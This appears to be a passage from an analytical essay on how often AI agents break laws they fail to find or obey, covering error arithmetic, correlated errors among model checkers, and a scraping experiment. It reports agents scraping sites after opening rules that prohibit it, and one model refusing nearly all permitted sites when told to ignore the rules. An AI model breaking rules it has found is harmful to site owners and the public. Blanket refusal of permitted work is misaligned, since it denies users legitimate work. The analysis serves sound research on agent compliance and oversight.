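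The chance that the default act breaks the rule also varies widely. In the copyright experiment, half of the images were copyrighted, so an agent that ignored copyright would break the law about half the time. Imperial, Slate and Kolt found in *ScrapeBench* (2026) that 1,626 of 1,895 popular websites prohibit scraping, the automated collection of a website's content, so an agent that never checked would violate a site's policy 86% of the time.

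If the agent also wrongly reports a rule for 5% of the other 9,800 actions, these false alarms stop 490 lawful actions. It correctly reports a rule for 174 actions, so only 26% of its 664 alarms are right. The 5% assumed here is close to STARA's false-alarm rate of about 6% after the researchers corrected the answer key. Under the original key, the rate was about 19%, which would stop roughly 1,860 lawful actions.

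A benchmark's precision score can therefore be very misleading. STARA's precision was 0.76 against the original answer key, in a test where about 42% of the answers were yes. If a rule applied to only 2% of actions and the error rates stayed the same, STARA's precision would be about 0.09.

### When several rules govern one act

An agent can find most of the rules that apply to an act and still break the law by missing one. If five rules apply and the agent has an independent 87% chance of finding each, it finds all five about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). At least four provisions apply to the battery sale, so the agent's chance of finding them all is at most 57%.

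Misses may not be independent. If an agent that misses one rule tends to miss the others too, it finds the complete set more often, up to 87% of the time. It still misses an average of 0.65 rules per act, but the misses fall on fewer acts.

The same multiplication applies within a single rule. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) points out that an action complies with a rule only if it meets every condition, so the chance of getting them all right shrinks geometrically as the number of conditions grows. Rhodes also cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in the Code of Federal Regulations.

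### When every copy has the same blind spot

Suppose 1,000 shops use copies of the same agent, and the copies take the 10,000 actions between them. If the copies make independent errors, they will usually commit between 6 and 20 breaches in total. At the other extreme, if a single rule governs all 200 of the relevant actions, and all the copies miss it or none do, there is an 87% chance of no breaches and a 13% chance of 100. The expected total is 13 in both cases.

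Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. More than a third of STARA's misses came from two of the 40 types of question, which suggests that errors cluster. A clean record is then weaker evidence of safety, because the agent may not yet have needed the rule it misses. When that rule does apply, many shops running the same agent break the law at once, but a single correction fixes every copy.

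Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one for each user alone. This result probably has little bearing on legal research, because their model is about firms competing for the same job applicants, while whether one shop misses a battery rule doesn't depend on what other shops do.

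Shared errors also make repeated checks less useful. A standard formula converts n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent checkers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone (70.2%).

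Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, since the reference answers were majority votes among 100 people who often disagreed.

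*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, which suggests that the best pair of models may also be among the least independent.

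Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers compare. For example, two models may fail together only because a question is hard. The reason for a shared failure matters less to the shop owner, who needs to know how often both models miss a rule.

The chance that two checkers both miss a rule is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is each checker's chance of missing it and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies this formula to the illustrative case, assuming that the agent stops if either checker reports a rule and that false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

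| Second check | Correlation | Expected breaches | Lawful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13 | 490 |
| Same model | 0.68 | 9.4 | 640 |
| Different model | 0.39 | 6.1 | 770 |
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.7 | 960 |

These correlations come from forecasting and language tests, so the figures for law could be quite different. A second check by the same model may well help less than the table suggests, because every copy will miss a rule that the model never learned. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates the correlation from a small set of questions with trusted answers, and an agent's developer could do the same with legal questions.

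### Why benchmark scores don't fit the formula

Benchmark scores can't simply go into the formula as r, for several reasons that push the estimate in different directions.

Nearly all legal benchmarks give the model the legal question, so they don't test whether an agent would think to search for the law, and predictions based on their scores undercount breaches. Suppose an agent with a recall of 0.87 thinks to search for the law in only half of the 200 governed actions. Its effective recall is 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.435, and it commits about 57 breaches instead of 13. In the copyright experiment, Hui and colleagues found that agents often didn't search for the law.

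Benchmarks such as Legal Research Bench also tend to contain hard questions, which makes the prediction too high for routine business. Many of the rules a shop has to follow are on the first page of web search results. The formula partly allows for this by counting only non-obvious rules. On the other hand, few tests cover town and county codes, where recall may be worse.

Scoring an agent's answers instead of its actions can overstate or understate how often it would break the law. A benchmark can fail an answer that would have kept the user within the law, as when Kimi K2.6 correctly advised the haulage company but cited nothing. An agent can also find a rule and then break it. If the agent in the illustrative case obeys only 90% of the rules it finds, it commits about 22 breaches instead of 13.

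Errors in the answer keys probably make recall look too high, because a tool isn't penalized for missing a rule that the key also omits. The age of the tested models makes it look too low for current models, since newer models generally do better. The net effect is unclear. Failure to search is probably the largest problem for current agents, because agents did so badly in the two experiments that tested their actions without mentioning the law.

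### Whether agents obey the rules they find

The scraping experiment is the clearest evidence that finding a rule isn't enough. Imperial and colleagues asked six models to scrape the landing page of each website. A site counted as prohibiting scraping if either its terms of service or its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, prohibited it. Downloading any ordinary page from such a site counted as a violation. The table gives the share of these sites that each model, and a group of human participants, did not scrape.

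| | No mention of rules | Links to the rules | Full text and a legal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 42% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 17% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14% | 61% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 8% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 8% | 14% |
| People | 49% | 57% | 65% |

When GPT-5.2 received links to the rules, it opened every robots.txt file and 83% of the terms of service, yet it complied only 14% of the time. Agents gave a reason for scraping in 535 of the 1,260 violations analysed. In about 70% of those 535, the agent concluded that robots.txt allowed scraping, and it disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permission.

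Of the 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping, 1,024 do so only in their terms of service, so an agent that relies on robots.txt will get most of them wrong. An agent that finds the federal rule on shipping batteries and then stops looking makes a similar mistake.

Compliance rates alone can also be misleading. When the instructions said to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also 98.5% of the sites that didn't. It was apparently reacting to the instruction instead of checking each site. When the prompt contained the text of the rules without a warning, Claude complied 84% of the time and wrongly refused only 8% of the permitted sites.

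People complied far more often than the models when nobody mentioned rules, but they also declined to scrape 39% of the permitted sites. They had to decide whether to press a "scrape" button for each site, which may have made them more cautious than an ordinary instruction would have.

The results don't apply directly to regulations because terms of service are contracts, the agents had direct instructions to scrape, and downloading one landing page is a minor violation. The models are also several months old. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's recall can be nearly perfect even when most of its actions are non-compliant. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a related benchmark that checks whether agents follow the required rules at every step of a task, rather than only producing a result that looks compliant.

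### What proposals for law-following AI assume

Some legal scholars want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. In the best-known proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require this at least in high-stakes settings such as government, where an agent might otherwise carry out illegal orders that a human official would refuse.

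O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal assumes that future agents will find the applicable laws and track changes to them. They infer this from the rapid progress of language models, which can already search the web and reason about legal texts. They acknowledge that the models tested on one benchmark recalled legal rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. They also accept that agents should sometimes consult human lawyers, but argue that consulting them on every legal question would make agents much less efficient and the proposal much less attractive.

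They add that the assumption is true by definition for the agents they have in mind, which can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert. But expert performance isn't enough to prevent breaches when an agent acts many times. The Labor Department's attorneys found at most about 84% of the unemployment insurance provisions. An agent with that recall would commit about 16 breaches in the illustrative case.

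The proposal depends less on search if it covers only the most serious laws, because an agent doesn't need to look up whether murder or extortion is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and suggest that requiring agents to obey every law may be too burdensome. However, Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the proposal as a general obligation to comply with the law. On that reading, a law-following agent would also have to find § 20-610.

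O'Keefe and colleagues describe such an agent as one that refrains from actions it believes would violate a law it has to follow. An agent that has never found § 20-610 has no such belief, so it could sell the uncertified battery and still fit the description. A stricter version could require a reasonable search before the agent acts, but someone would then have to decide how much searching is reasonable.

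Instructions to obey the law don't seem to be enough by themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification already tells its models to comply with applicable laws, but they say it is unclear how well the models do so. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, chose a copyrighted image about 40% of the time when nobody mentioned copyright.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes a discussion of the idea among more than forty scholars. One concern was whether the cases in legal benchmarks represent real ones. Another was that agents that automatically follow every law could give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to apply so strictly. By this argument, some of the harm from better legal research would come from rules the agent correctly finds, which the formula doesn't count as false alarms.

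In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a company that AI agents run without human oversight, and argues that the agents' actions will comply with or violate the law whether or not it recognises the agents as persons. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that lawmakers didn't design existing laws for small decisions by billions of agents. Some acts that are harmless when one person does them may cause harm at that scale, so even agents that never break the law could do damage.

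### How the remedies compare

Each remedy changes a different part of the formula. The table applies several of them to the illustrative case, using round numbers for the effects that nobody has measured.

| Remedy | Quantity it changes | Breaches before | Breaches after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower domain, with half as many governed actions | g | 13 | 6.5 | The agent does less |
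| Exhaustive scan, raising recall from 0.29 to 0.87 | r | 71 | 13 | Computing time |
| Second, different model | r | 13 | 6.1 | More false alarms |
| Person reviews every alarm | None for missed rules | 13 | 13 | Staff time |
| Stricter default that halves the chance of a breach | b | 13 | 6.5 | Some lawful sales lost |

Narrowing the domain is probably the most reliable remedy, because it can also raise recall. If an agent only sells batteries to addresses in New York, a lawyer can list the rules once and the agent can use the list for every sale. The domain has to be narrow in geography as well as subject, since an agent that ships the same battery nationwide needs the rules of every state and city. Somebody also has to update the list when the law changes.

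An exhaustive scan suits an agent with a wider range of tasks. At STARA's speed, surveying all fifty states on fifty questions would take about 165 hours, or 42 with four tasks running at once, and the agent could use the answers for all 10,000 actions. But a scan can't answer questions nobody thought to ask or find rules in texts it doesn't include, such as city codes.

A second model helps most when its errors differ from the first model's. Using a model from another company is a sensible start, but searching different sources may matter more. Two models that search the same database will both miss § 20-610 if the database has no city codes.

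Referral to a person helps with rules that the agent finds or suspects, but not with the 26 that it misses without raising an alarm. In the illustrative case, a person would review 664 alarms. If the default act would have broken half of the 174 rules that the agent found, these reviews could prevent 87 breaches and let the 490 lawful actions go ahead. At $50 per review, that is about $380 for each breach prevented.

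Agents may also be bad at deciding which questions to refer to a person. Rhodes tested whether four models could identify the conditions in a rule that a fixed computer check can settle. Such a check can determine whether a firm made a disclosure within three business days, but deciding whether a conflict of interest is "material" takes judgement. If a model wrongly treats materiality as a simple check, the question never reaches a person, and every copy of the agent can repeat the mistake.

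On the EU AI Act, the four models disagreed about 65% of the conditions. On the rules of an AI agent already in use, they more often made the same mistake. For these rules, when all four agreed that a fixed check was enough, they were right only 83% of the time. A language model supplied most of the reference labels, so these figures are approximate. Rhodes recommends testing the check itself, for instance by changing the facts it is supposed to depend on and seeing whether its result changes.

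A stricter default can prevent breaches even if nobody finds the rule. If the shop stocks only batteries certified to UL 2271, it meets both the state's and the city's certification requirements, even if the agent knows only about the state's. This works when one standard meets the requirements of several places, but it doesn't help with duties the owner wouldn't think of, such as including a manual in four languages.

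The owner could also pay a lawyer to check a sample of the actions that raised no alarm. Only this measure would show how many rules the agent misses. Grouping the actions by type and place and checking one from each group would be better than sampling at random, because if the agent misses a rule in one battery sale to Brooklyn, it probably misses that rule in all of them. Only 26 of the 9,336 unflagged actions involve a missed rule, so a random check of 500 would find one or two.
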